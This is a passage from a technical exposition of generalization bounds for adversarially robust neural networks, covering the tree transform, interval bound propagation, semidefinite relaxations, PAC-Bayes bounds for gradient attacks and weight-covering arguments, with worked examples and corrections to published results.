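Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but inside the logarithm, so L layers add (L log 2)/λ to the bound instead of multiplying it by 2^L. With ten hidden layers, 2^L is 1,024, while √(2L log 2) + 1 is about 4.7.

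After L rounds, a single path is left. Its contribution is at most P times

a·Σ_i σ_i x_i + ε‖a‖_{r*} |Σ_i σ_i y_i|,

where a is a row of W_1. This is almost the expression for a linear classifier. The attack again enters through one sum of random signs, since a path's perturbation depends on the example only through its label. To finish the proof, let

Z = P · ( M₂‖Σ_i σ_i x_i‖_2 + Mε|Σ_i σ_i y_i| ) and C = P(M₂R + Mε).

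The mean of Z is at most C√n, by the same calculation as for linear functions. Flipping one random sign changes Z by at most 2C, so the estimate behind McDiarmid's inequality bounds the logarithm of the mean of exp(λ(Z − E[Z])) by λ²C²n/2. Altogether,

n · Rad_S(TF) ≤ (L log 2)/λ + λC²n/2 + C√n.

Setting λ = √(2L log 2)/(C√n) minimises the right side and gives the lemma. For L = 0 the lemma becomes the bound for linear classifiers, except that the attack term is twice as large because this proof uses the absolute value of the random sum, while the linear proof keeps only its positive part.

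Peeling does not work directly on the exact worst-case loss. As Xiao and colleagues explain, the worst input for the whole network generally differs from the worst input for the network without its output layer. In the two-layer example, the worst input for the network is (1.4, 0.6), while the difference unit on its own is lowest when v = 0.4. Removing the output layer therefore does not leave the adversarial complexity of a smaller network. The transform avoids this by fixing every perturbation before peeling starts.

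The factor √L is not always necessary. Golowich and colleagues point out that ReLU networks with one unit in every layer after the input compute the same functions as a single ReLU, however deep they are, so their complexity depends only on the product of the weights. For ordinary networks, *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) refines the Frobenius-norm bound of Golowich and colleagues so that it often has no explicit dependence on depth. However, Golowich and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that some product of norms is generally unavoidable.

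### The risk bound

Let ℓ be a loss with values in [0, 1] that never rises with the margin and has slope at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

AdvRisk(f) ≤ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(Tf(x_i, y_i), y_i) + 2P(M₂R + Mε)(√(2L log 2) + 1)/√n + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The paper's corollary states that the adversarial risk of f equals the expected loss of Tf. "Equals" should be "is at most", because the transform only gives an upper bound. For the network 11s(x) − 10s(x), the adversarial risk was 0.1 and the expected loss of Tf was 1.

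For a network with two hidden layers, n = 60,000, R = 10, M₂ = 1, M = 10, P = 4 and ε = 0.1, we get M₂R + Mε = 11 and a complexity term of 2 × 4 × 11 × 2.67/245 = 0.96. The attack accounts for one eleventh of this term, or 0.087. The bound is almost vacuous, mostly because the complexity term would be 0.87 even without an attack.

Khim and Loh's extensions to several classes and to regression follow the linear case, with the tree transform in place of the supremum transform.

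### The cost of computing the transform

One could use the bound by training a network to minimise the average loss of Tf. Khim and Loh considered this impractical except for small networks, because every path has its own perturbation. A network with hidden layers of 500 and 150 units has 500 × 150 = 75,000 perturbations for each input.

They propose restricting the network to reduce the number of distinct perturbations. One restriction fixes the signs of the weights in some layers, which fixes the signs of the paths. Another puts a common limit c on the dual norms of the first-layer rows and uses εc as the size of every perturbation, which loosens the bound a little more. In their example, all weights before the output layer are non-negative, and the last hidden layer has two units, one with a non-negative output weight and one with a non-positive output weight. All paths through the same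 unit then have the same sign, so only two perturbations remain, +εc and −εc. These restrictions make the network less flexible and add constraints to the training problem.

That example is more restrictive than necessary. The sign of a path does not depend on the first weight matrix, so W_1 could keep its negative entries. If W_1 were non-negative, as in the example, and the inputs were images with pixel values between 0 and 1, no ReLU would ever receive a negative input, and the network would be reduced to a linear classifier.

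In fact, the full transform is cheap to compute for any network. A unit may lie on thousands of paths, but each path uses either its smallest or its largest value, given the ranges of the units below it. Two numbers per unit are therefore enough. In the two-layer example, they are:

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| h_2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h_1 + h_2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| h_1 − h_2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
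| Score | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Tf is the smallest score for label +1 and the largest for label −1. For a network with hidden layers of 500 and 150 units and a single output, computing both requires 1,302 numbers instead of 75,000 perturbations and takes about as much work as running the network twice.

This calculation is interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues introduced for certified training, where the training loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes its first step for ℓ_∞ attacks. The interval for each first-layer unit is centred at the unit's ordinary input and extends on either side by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the dual norm of the weight row, as in the tree transform. With several classes, the method bounds differences between scores, which can be tighter than transforming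 each score separately.

### A Lipschitz penalty instead of the transformed loss

Khim and Loh's second bound adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. Let Λ(f) be the largest dual norm of a first-layer row, multiplied by the ℓ_∞ operator norms of all later matrices. Neither an attack nor the transform can change the score by more than εΛ(f), because each layer multiplies the largest change in its inputs by at most its operator norm.

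The loss is the cross-entropy log₂(1 + e^{−m}), where m is the margin. It is convex, so when the margin falls, the loss rises by at most the size of the fall times the slope at the lower margin. The transformed training loss is therefore at most

(1/n) Σ_i log₂(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))) + εΛ(f) · (1/n) Σ_i q_i,

where q_i = 1/(ln 2 · (1 + exp(m_i))) and m_i = y_i Tf(x_i, y_i) is the transformed margin. The complexity and confidence terms stay the same. The penalty resembles the one for linear classifiers, with a smooth weight q_i replacing the share of points whose attacked margin is below 1.

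In the two-layer example Λ(f) = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the penalty allows for a drop of 0.8, which is exactly the drop from 2 to 1.2. The losses for label +1 are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.18 |
| True worst-case loss | 0.27 |
| Loss of Tf | 0.38 |
| Ordinary loss plus penalty | 0.45 |

The paper's formula for the slope should include the factor 1/ln 2, because its loss uses base-2 logarithms. The bound should also be stated for the capped loss, because the proof caps the loss at 1, as it does for the hinge loss in the linear case. As in that case, the bound also holds for the error rate under attack.

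The penalty does not make training easier as it stands, because q_i depends on Tf. Replacing q_i by its largest possible value, 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, gives a penalty that depends only on the weights, but it penalizes even examples far from the decision boundary. Khim and Loh found it unclear how to turn this bound into a useful training method.

### How much the attack adds

Khim and Loh conclude that attacks have a limited effect on generalization, since they add only a term of order 1/√n to the complexity, and that robust generalization should therefore not be "impossibly difficult" for two classes. This is fair for the complexity term, but the attack also affects the training loss, and that effect is not divided by √n.

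Both effects depend on the same product of norms. In the numerical example above, the attack adds 0.087 to the complexity term. It can also lower the transformed margin of every training example by up to εPM = 0.1 × 4 × 10 = 4. A network whose ordinary margins are all 3 could then have a transformed ramp loss of 1 on the whole training set, and the bound would be vacuous for any number of examples. Khim and Loh mention a penalty linear in ε in their second bound, but they base their conclusion on the complexity term.

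Awasthi and colleagues object that a bound for such a surrogate may imply nothing useful about the true adversarial loss. Xiao and colleagues make the objection more specific. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss of f at attacked inputs, not the loss of Tf, which is the training term in the bound. The theorem also limits the gap between the expected and average losses of Tf, rather than the robust generalization gap. Both losses of Tf can be far above the corresponding losses of f under attack.

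The first of these objections no longer applies when training uses interval bound propagation, because the training loss is then the loss of Tf, and in some cases this loss can be made small. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that gradient descent on this loss brings the robust training error of a two-layer ReLU network to zero with high probability, if the network is wide enough and ε is small enough. But width can increase the complexity term, because P depends on the ℓ_1 norms of the rows. A row of 10,000 weights of size 0.01 has Euclidean norm 1 but ℓ_1 norm 100. The tree transform therefore gives a useful guarantee only if training keeps both the transformed loss and these ℓ_1 norms small.

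## Neural networks: bounds for a relaxation or a specific attack

Like the tree transform, a semidefinite relaxation gives a computable overestimate of the worst-case attack, but it can be much tighter when units share the same inputs. Another approach bounds only the error under one fixed attack, such as a single gradient step.

### A semidefinite relaxation for one hidden layer

In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) bound the effect of an ℓ_∞ attack on a network f(x) = Σ_j c_j s(a_j·x), where a_j holds the first-layer weights of unit j and c_j is its output weight. They derive the bound in three steps.

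1. Integrating the gradient along the line from x to x′ shows that the score changes by at most ε times the largest ℓ_1 norm of the gradient in the attack ball.
2. The gradient is Σ_j c_j g_j a_j, where g_j is the slope of unit j's activation. Only some combinations of slopes occur near x, but the relaxation allows any g_j between 0 and 1. The largest ℓ_1 norm is then the maximum of Σ_j c_j g_j ⟨t, a_j⟩ over all such slopes and all t with entries between −1 and 1.
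3. This maximum resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about splitting a graph in two. The standard remedy rewrites each slope as (1 + g′_j)/2, so that every variable lies between −1 and 1. It then replaces each variable, and the constant 1, by a vector of length at most 1, and each product by an inner product. The result is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that standard software can solve.

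Let S(c) be the solution. No attack of radius ε can change the score by more than εS(c).

For example, let f = s(u + v) + s(u − v), with input (1.5, 0.5), label +1 and ε = 0.1. The score is 3 and the true worst score is 2.8. The first two steps are exact here, since the largest ℓ_1 norm of the gradient is 2. The third step raises this 2 to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, so the SDP gives a lower bound of 2.76 on the score. The tree transform gives 2.6, because it allows v to decrease in one unit and increase in the other. But the SDP isn't always tighter. For s(x) + s(−x) at x = 0.05, the tree transform gives the exact worst score of 0, while the SDP gives −0.05.

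The matrix printed in the paper gives an invalid bound because it couples the constant 1 with the slopes instead of with t. For f = s(u − v), the bound limits the change in score to ε, but an attacker can raise the score at (1, 0) from 1 to 1 + 2ε. Yin and colleagues copied this matrix. The derivation above uses the correct coupling.

S(c) depends only on the weights, so solving the SDP once per pair of classes covers every input. In the MNIST experiments, this took about 10 minutes per pair, or 8 hours per network. But because the SDP doesn't depend on the image, it also allows combinations of active units that no attack on a particular image could produce.

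Training can reduce this looseness. By convex duality, S(c) is the minimum of an expression that contains the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Any value of that expression is a valid upper bound, so training can minimise it together with the ordinary loss. With 500 hidden units and ε = 0.1, this method produced a network with 4.2% error on unattacked test images. Raghunathan and colleagues compared it with a network of the same shape that Kolter and Wong had trained on a bound from linear programming.

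| Bound used in training | Error under PGD | Largest possible error, by SDP | Largest possible error, by linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear programming | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each relaxation gives an informative bound only for the network trained with it. For example, an ordinary adversarially trained network of the same shape had 11% error under PGD, but its SDP bound was far higher.

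### The margin bound for the relaxation

Yin and colleagues turned this certificate into a bound for new data. Let c_k be the output weights of class k, and let S_max be the largest S(c_k) among the K classes. An attack changes each score by at most εS_max, so it lowers the margin by at most 2εS_max.

The hypothesis class limits the spectral norms of the two weight matrices by τ₁ and τ₂. The absolute values of all first-layer weights add up to at most b₁, and the Euclidean norms of the K output rows add up to at most b₂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate under attack is then at most the share of training points with ordinary margin at most γ + 2εS_max, plus

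(2/γ) · ( A + εb₁b₂/√n ) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The term A bounds the complexity without an attack. For inputs of Euclidean norm at most R it is

A = 4/n^{3/2} + (60 R log n · log(2d_max)/√n) · τ₁τ₂ · ( (b₁/τ₁)^{2/3} + (b₂/τ₂)^{2/3} )^{3/2},

where d_max is the largest of the input dimension, the number of hidden units and K. The published theorem has A/γ instead of 2A/γ, because it leaves out the factor 2 from the generalization theorem. Its attack term is still correct, since a sharper estimate of the random signs makes up for the missing factor.

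The attack term is simple because the penalty 2εS_max is the same for every training point. As with a linear classifier, it multiplies a single sum of random signs, whose positive part averages at most √n/2. What remains is to bound S_max. All the vectors in the SDP have length at most 1, so their inner products lie between −1 and 1, and

S(c) ≤ Σ_j |c_j| ‖a_j‖_1 ≤ b₁b₂.

The ℓ_1 limit on the first layer matters here because, under a limit on the Frobenius norm, the sum of absolute weights could reach √(dm) times that limit for m hidden units, or 626 times for d = 784 and m = 500. With b₁ fixed, the dimension appears only in the factor log(2d_max) inside A.

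As with linear classifiers, however, treating b₁ as fixed can hide a dependence on dimension when the weights are dense. If the first layer has 500 dense rows, each with Euclidean norm 1 and ℓ_1 norm 28, then b₁ is 14,000. Suppose each of ten output rows also has Euclidean norm 1, spread evenly over the units, so b₂ = 10. For ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and n = 60,000, the attack term is 114. It is this large mostly because the last inequality replaces every output weight by b₂. The middle expression is 626, and using it directly reduces the attack term to 0.51. That expression is also at most PM, the product of norms in the attack term of the tree transform, so the two methods depend on the weights in a similar way.

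Even then the bound is vacuous. With R = 10 and all four norm limits equal to 1, 2A is above 1,000, while the attack adds less than 0.001. The theorem is useful for showing how the attack enters the bound, but not for certifying a network of this size.

### Why the method stops at one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, each slope g_j appears once in the gradient, so multiplying by t gives a quadratic expression. With two hidden layers, the gradient contains products of slopes from both layers, so multiplying by t gives a cubic expression. The MAXCUT relaxation does not apply directly to cubic expressions.

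Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, later relaxed the ReLU itself, an approach that works at any depth. This semidefinite program also gave useful guarantees for three networks trained without it. But its solution depends on the input, so the penalty is no longer one number shared by all examples, and the proof by Yin and colleagues does not carry over. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that this relaxation is exact for a restricted form of the attack problem with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions. With several layers, it is usually too pessimistic.

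### Bounding the error under one attack

A bound for a relaxation covers every attack within the radius, whereas a bound for a fixed attack rule covers only that rule. A stronger attack can succeed on examples where the rule fails.

A one-step gradient attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. For example, the score u + 10v² + 0.07 is 0.095 at the point (0, 0.05), and its gradient there is (1, 1). If the label is +1 and the attack has ℓ_2 radius 0.1, a full step against the gradient leads to (−0.071, −0.021), where the score is still positive at about 0.004. But the point (−0.086, 0), also within the radius, has a score of −0.016. If all the data looked like this, the error under the one-step attack would be 0 and the adversarial risk would be 1. Real networks show a milder version of the problem, such as the drop in accuracy between PGD and AutoAttack described earlier.

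Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, proved PAC-Bayes bounds for three specific attacks. The simplest is the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes one step of Euclidean length ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

The proof adds random noise to the trained weights. If the noise changes no score by more than γ/4 with probability at least 1/2, the gap is at most

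4 √( (KL + log(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from a distribution fixed before training. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation ξ in every weight, it is the sum of all squared weights divided by 2ξ², so a network that tolerates more noise has a smaller bound.

Under attack, noise in the weights also changes the gradient, which changes the attacked input. If the gradient is tiny, the noise can reverse the attack's direction. For example, changing the gradient from (0.001, 0) to (−0.001, 0) moves the attacked input by 2ε. Farnia and colleagues therefore assume that the gradient of the loss has norm at least κ everywhere within ε of the possible inputs. A change of size Δ in the gradient then moves the attacked input by at most εΔ/κ. They also assume that the derivatives of the activation and the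 loss change smoothly. This allows the hyperbolic tangent and the ELU (a smoothed ReLU) but excludes the ReLU.

Let the network have L weight matrices, counting the output layer, and at most h units per layer. Let Π be the product of all the spectral norms, and let

G = Π · Σ_i ( ‖W_1‖_2 ⋯ ‖W_i‖_2 ) and C = εG/κ.

Up to a constant and a smaller logarithmic term, the gap under FGM is at most

( (R + ε) L √(h log(Lh)) / (γ√n) ) · Π(1 + C) · √( Σ_i ‖W_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖_2² ).

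Setting ε = 0 makes C = 0 and gives the ordinary bound. For five matrices of spectral norm 1, G is 5. With ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, C is 50, so the factor 1 + C makes the bound 51 times as large as the ordinary one. Since κ can't exceed Π = 1 in this example, C is at least 0.5.

For r gradient steps of size α, the bound replaces ε/κ in C by

(α/κ) · (1 + q + q² + … + q^{r−1}), where q = 2αG/κ.

If q is below 1, this sum stays bounded however many steps the attacker takes, but otherwise it can grow without limit as steps are added. The experiments used 15 steps of size 2ε/15, which with the numbers above gives q ≈ 13 and C above 10^16.

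The third rule, Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM), has no fixed radius and instead penalizes the attacker's shift by λ/2 times its squared Euclidean length. If G is smaller than λ, the attacker's problem has a single solution that changes smoothly with the weights, and κ does not appear in the bound.

Xiao, Sun and Luo, in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023), point out that the condition on κ is hard to verify and that the FGM bound becomes infinite as κ tends to 0. Farnia and colleagues support the condition with a plot of gradient norms at the training points of a normalized network, but the theorem requires the condition to hold at every point within ε of any possible input. Successful training can also make the condition harder to satisfy, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss tends to shrink as a network becomes more confident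 in the right answer. Xiao, Sun and Luo avoid the condition by applying PAC-Bayes to the exact worst-case loss.

### Spectral normalization in practice

The bound contains products of spectral norms, so Farnia and colleagues propose limiting these norms during training. Spectral normalization replaces each matrix W by W/max(1, ‖W‖_2/β), which leaves W unchanged if its spectral norm is at most β. For a convolutional layer, they estimate the norm of the whole operation. An earlier method normalized only the small kernel that the layer applies at each position, and with β = 1.6 it left the two convolutional layers with true norms of 7.7 and 7.5.

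The following accuracies, in percent, are for AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Training and testing used the same attack.

| Attack | Training, without | Test, without | Training, with | Test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 79 | 100 | 79 |
| One ℓ_2 step | 98 | 54 | 93 | 63 |
| 15 ℓ_2 steps | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| 15 ℓ_∞ steps | 99 | 44 | 86 | 54 |
| WRM | 100 | 61 | 76 | 65 |

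Under 15 ℓ_2 steps, the gap fell from 49 points to 30, mostly because test accuracy improved. Under WRM, it fell from 39 points to 11, mostly because the network fitted the training data less well. A residual network's test accuracy under 15 ℓ_2 steps rose from 49% to 55%, with no loss of training accuracy.

Normalization did not reduce the reported test accuracy in any of the 42 combinations of data, network and training method. This is partly by design, because β was chosen using 500 validation examples and the options included no normalization. For AlexNet under the ℓ_2 attack, normalization reached 60% validation accuracy, compared with 55% for weight decay, 54% for batch normalization and 52% for dropout. The comparison somewhat favours normalization because it reports results for only one strength each of weight decay and dropout.

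The results support spectral normalization as a practical method. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, since many ways of restricting a network reduce overfitting. ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, also benefited about as much as ELU networks.

### Low-rank and unfolding networks

In *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks* (2021), Gao and Wang bounded the Rademacher complexity under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Their bound uses the spectral norms and ranks of the weight matrices. According to Xiao, Sun and Luo, the analysis relies on assumptions similar to those of Farnia and colleagues.

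Low rank can remove the dependence on depth. Gao's dissertation, *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, explains that a low-rank network is a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of a few variables. The complexity of this class of functions depends on the number of variables and the Lipschitz constant, not on the number of layers. Gao and Wang found results consistent with this prediction in experiments on synthetic data. They also proved that the complexity under attack exceeds the ordinary complexity, but as with linear classifiers, this alone does not show that the generalization gap is larger.

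In *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, Kouni (2025) analysed networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm. The networks reconstruct a signal from a few noisy measurements, a task called compressed sensing. All L layers share one matrix with N rows, which maps the signal to a representation with few large entries. The attack is a single gradient step of Euclidean length ε on the measurements. Kouni again assumes that the gradient norm is at least κ, and also assumes bounded inputs and outputs.

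The resulting bound grows roughly like √(NL log(1 + ε)). This formula omits terms that remain at ε = 0, where it wrongly gives a gap of zero. The proof shows that the attacked output is a Lipschitz function of the shared matrix, then covers the set of possible matrices. The Lipschitz constant may grow exponentially with the depth L, but the covering argument uses only its logarithm, which grows in proportion to L.

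Kouni compares this rate with earlier bounds proportional to ε times the product of the layers' spectral norms. For ten layers of norm 2, that product is 1,024, so the new dependence on depth is far better. But if every layer has norm 1, the product stays at 1 at any depth, while √L keeps growing.

In experiments on real data, networks with larger N were more robust as the attack level increased, even though the bound grows with N. These findings are compatible because the bound covers only the gap, while robustness also depends on the training error. Both results are for squared reconstruction error under a one-step gradient attack, so they give no guarantee for classification or against stronger attacks.

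## Neural networks: bounds on the exact worst-case loss

Bounding the robust generalization gap itself requires the complexity of the exact worst-case loss, with no relaxation or fixed attack rule. This is difficult because the attacker's best perturbation changes with the weights. For example, the linear classifiers f and g with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 2) both give the input (1, 1), labeled +1, a score of 1. An ℓ_∞ attack of radius 0.1 can lower the score of f to 0.9, at (0.9, 1), and the score of g to 0.7, at (1.1, 0.9). A cover that compares functions only on the clean sample could treat f and g as the same function, although their worst-case margins differ.

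In deep networks, the same dependence prevents layer peeling from working, as described earlier. It also breaks the usual layer-by-layer covering proofs, because under attack the input to layer 2, for example, depends on the weights of layer 5.

### Comparing two networks at one input

A short inequality removes much of the difficulty. Let h₁ and h₂ be continuous functions, and take both maxima over the same attack ball. Then some point x̄ in the ball satisfies

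|max h₁ − max h₂| ≤ |h₁(x̄) − h₂(x̄)|.

Suppose max h₁ is the larger maximum, and let x̄ be a point where h₁ attains it. Since max h₂ is at least h₂(x̄), the difference of the maxima is at most h₁(x̄) − h₂(x̄). The same argument works for minima. In the example, x̄ is (1.1, 0.9), where f scores 1.1 and g scores 0.7, a difference of 0.4. The lowest scores differ by only 0.2.

If two networks are close everywhere in the attack balls, their worst-case losses are also close, and showing this doesn't require a formula for the worst input. Awasthi and colleagues used this step in a proof for shallow networks. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao and colleagues stated it as a general lemma and called x̄ an intermediate adversarial example. For the functions x ↦ wx with |w| ≤ W and |x| ≤ R, requiring closeness throughout the attack balls enlarges the cover only from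 about WR/ζ functions to about W(R + ε)/ζ.

Adversarial attacks increase the risk bound more for networks than for linear classifiers, because the cover has to be accurate throughout the attack balls instead of only at n points. Most of the upper bounds below differ in how many networks such a cover needs.

### A lower bound that contains √d

Yin and colleagues proved a limit on how small these bounds can be. Their class contains all ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most Π. For the margins under an ℓ_∞ attack, some constant c > 0 satisfies

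AdvRad_S ≥ cΠ · ( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) ),

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths. If every input has Euclidean norm R, the expression in brackets is (R + ε√d)/√n.

The proof shows that the class contains every linear function ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖_2 ≤ Π/2. Since z = s(z) − s(−z), where s is the ReLU, a network can compute ⟨w, x⟩ exactly. The first layer has the rows w and −w, the middle layers copy their inputs, and the output weights are 1 and −1. The first and last matrices have spectral norms √2‖w‖_2 and √2, so the product is 2‖w‖_2, which is at most Π. A class is at least as complex as any part of it, so the lower bounds for linear classifiers apply here too. With the constants given earlier for those bounds, c can be 1/(6√2), or about 0.12.

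For the setting without an attack, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky published a theorem in 2017 whose bound depends only logarithmically on the dimension. The theorem also limits the matrices' (2,1) norms, taken by rows, but such limits wouldn't remove the √d from the lower bound, because the Euclidean norms of the rows w and −w add up to 2‖w‖_2 however large ‖w‖_1 is. As with linear classifiers, though, the lower bound applies to the class of margins, so its growth with d need not carry over to a loss capped at 1.

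### A single ReLU unit

Awasthi and colleagues worked upwards from the smallest network, a single unit x ↦ s(⟨w, x⟩) with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. The attack turns its margin into y · s(⟨w, x⟩ − yε‖w‖_{r*}), and the complexity of these margins is at most

Rad_T(F) + εWD/(2√n).

Here F is the class of linear functions with the same weight limit, and D = max(d^{1−1/r−1/p}, 1) is the dimension factor from the linear theorem. The set T excludes the positive examples with ‖x_i‖_r ≤ ε. On those examples the attacker can bring the unit's input down to zero or below for every w, so the attacked margin is always 0 and can't fit noise. All negative examples stay in T. For example, at x = 0 with label −1, the attacker raises the output from 0 to ε‖w‖_{r*}, which depends on w.

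The contraction lemma removes the ReLU, and the rest of the proof follows the linear case. The refinement makes little difference for images. With ε = 0.1 and an ℓ_∞ attack, T excludes only positive images whose brightest pixel is at most 0.1.

The lower bound uses the fact that a ReLU unit scales with its weights. Fix a direction v with ‖v‖_p = 1, and let g_i be the attacked output s(⟨v, x_i⟩ − εy_i‖v‖_{r*}). For weights tv, every output is tg_i. The best t between 0 and W is W if the sum Σ σ_i y_i g_i is positive, and 0 otherwise. Khintchine's inequality then gives

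AdvRad_S ≥ (W/(2√2 n)) · √( Σ_i g_i² ),

and one may choose the best v. Suppose that, in the direction where the dual norm reaches D, the attacked output is at least βεD on k of the examples. The bound is then at least βεWD√k/(2√2 n). If k is a constant share of n, the dimension factor returns at the same rate as in the linear case. Awasthi and colleagues print k instead of √k in this last expression. That version can't be right, because for large n it would exceed their own upper bound.

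### One hidden layer

For a network Σ_j c_j s(w_j·x) with m hidden units, ‖w_j‖_p ≤ W and ‖c‖_1 ≤ Λ, Awasthi and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any activation with slope at most 1 that is zero at zero. Let R_r be the largest ℓ_r norm of a training input. The complexity of the worst-case margins is at most

(WΛD(R_r + ε)/√n) · ( 1 + √(d(m + 1) log(36n)) ).

The proof covers the weights themselves.

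1. Choose a finite grid of output vectors c, with every allowed vector within ℓ_1 distance Λ/(2√n) of the grid. Do the same for each w_j, within ℓ_p distance W/(2√n).
2. Round a given network to the nearest grid point. By the comparison inequality, its worst-case margin changes by at most the change in score at a single attacked input x̄.
3. The ℓ_{p*} norm of x̄ is at most D(R_r + ε), by the calculation that produced D in the linear case. The change in score is therefore at most WΛD(R_r + ε)/√n, which is the 1 in the last bracket.
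4. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of the finite grid. The logarithm of the grid's size is roughly the number of weights times log(6√n), which gives the square root.

The published versions of this theorem differ in the logarithm, which appears as log 36 in one place and log(9n) in another. The formula above follows the last line of the proof. The proof also takes the number of output weights to be d, but it is m, so the factor d(m + 1) should be m(d + 1). For 784 pixels and 500 units, these factors are 392,784 and 392,500.

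That count makes the bound large. With n = 60,000, the last bracket divided by √n is 9.8. For W = Λ = 1, R = 10, p = 2 and an ℓ_2 attack of radius 0.1, the bound is about 99, compared with roughly 0.04 for a linear classifier with the same norms. Choosing p ≤ r* still sets D to 1 but does not change the factor √(dm). Because the bound grows like the square root of the number of weights per example, it gives no useful guarantee for a network with more weights than examples, unless the norms are very small.

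### Counting sign patterns under attack

Awasthi and colleagues hoped to remove both d and m with an argument specific to the ReLU. They group the training examples by whether the input to each unit is positive, zero or negative under the worst attack. Within a group, the network is a linear function of its input. Let G be the largest possible number of groups, and let C be the number of groupings that the class can produce on the sample. For attack norms with 1 < r < ∞ and inputs of norm at least ε, their theorem replaces the bracket in the previous bound with C√G and also changes how the inputs are measured.

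The √G arises because the random sum over a group of k examples has size about √k, and these square roots add up to at most √(nG). The factor C arises because the proof adds the contributions of all groupings.

They give no bound on C, which can be large even in the simplest case. Take one unit in the plane and n positive examples spaced evenly around a circle, under an ℓ_2 attack. The unit stays active on the examples within some angle of w, and the attacker can switch it off on the others. As w turns, the arc of active examples turns with it, so there are at least n groupings unless the attack is very weak. Then C/√n is at least √n, so the bound grows with the sample size. On the same data, the direct bound for a single unit shrinks like 1/√n.

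The proof also assumes that all examples in a group share one worst perturbation. This fails when some units are exactly zero. For the network s(u) + s(−u) + s(v) and an ℓ_2 attack of radius 0.1, the worst shift is (−0.05, −0.087) at (0.05, 3) and (−0.02, −0.098) at (0.02, 3). Both attacks end at u = 0 and produce the same pattern. Examples with different labels can also share a pattern, although the attacker pushes them in opposite directions.

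For G there is a partial result. A sample shatters a set of units if the attacked examples can switch them on and off in every combination. If no more than t units can be shattered, a version of the Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the number of patterns by roughly m^t. Awasthi and colleagues limit t when the hidden weight vectors are orthogonal, every output weight is 1 and the attack is ℓ_2. With p = 2, their limit is

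t ≤ 4B²R²/(ε²w²),

where B limits the Frobenius norm of the matrix of these weight vectors and w is the length of the shortest one. But t vectors of length at least w already have a Frobenius norm of at least w√t, so t ≤ B²/w² without any argument about attacks. Since the theorem assumes R ≥ ε, this trivial limit is always the smaller one. For p < 2 the lemma measures the weights differently and can say more. The authors present adversarial shattering as a direction for further work, and a dimension-free bound for general shallow networks doesn't follow from it yet.

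### Deep networks: covering every weight matrix

The 2026 paper by Xiao and colleagues, which first circulated in 2022, extends the weight cover to any depth. Let the network have L weight matrices with Frobenius norms at most M_1, …, M_L, and an activation with slope at most 1 that is zero at zero. Let N be the total number of weights. For a loss with slope at most 1, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most

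(24/√n) · D(R_r + ε) · √(N log(3L)) · M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L,

with D = max(d^{1/2−1/r}, 1). If no layer, including the input, has more than h units, N is at most Lh², and the bound grows like h√(L log L).

The cover avoids the problem of moving inputs by never looking at them.

1. Cover the set of allowed matrices in each layer, so that some matrix in the cover is within Frobenius distance δ_j of W_j. For a matrix with N_j entries this takes at most (3M_j/δ_j)^{N_j} matrices.
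2. For a given network and its approximation, the comparison inequality supplies a shared input x̄.
3. Replace the layers one at a time at this input. The layers before and after layer j stretch lengths by at most their Frobenius norms, so replacing W_j changes the output by at most δ_j‖x̄‖_2 times the product of the other M_k.
4. Choose the δ_j so that every layer contributes the same error, and combine covers at all scales with Dudley's integral.

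With K classes and the ramp loss of width γ, the constant 24 becomes 48/γ, because the margin changes by at most twice the change in the score vector. The bound has no separate factor of K, though K still contributes to the size of the output layer.

The paper has a companion bound in which M_j limits the largest ℓ_1 norm of a row in layer j, and this bound has no factor D for any attack norm. Under an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 0.1 on images with pixel values up to 1, its input factor is 1.1, compared with √784 × 1.1 = 30.8 in the Frobenius version. The 30.8 is larger than necessary, because the proof uses only the Euclidean length of x̄, which is at most R + ε√d, or 12.8 for images of Euclidean norm 10. Whether the row version gives a smaller bound overall depends on the weights. A 100 × 100 identity matrix has Frobenius norm 10 and largest row ℓ_1 norm 1, but a matrix with a single nonzero row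 of 100 entries equal to 0.1 has Frobenius norm 1 and largest row ℓ_1 norm 10.

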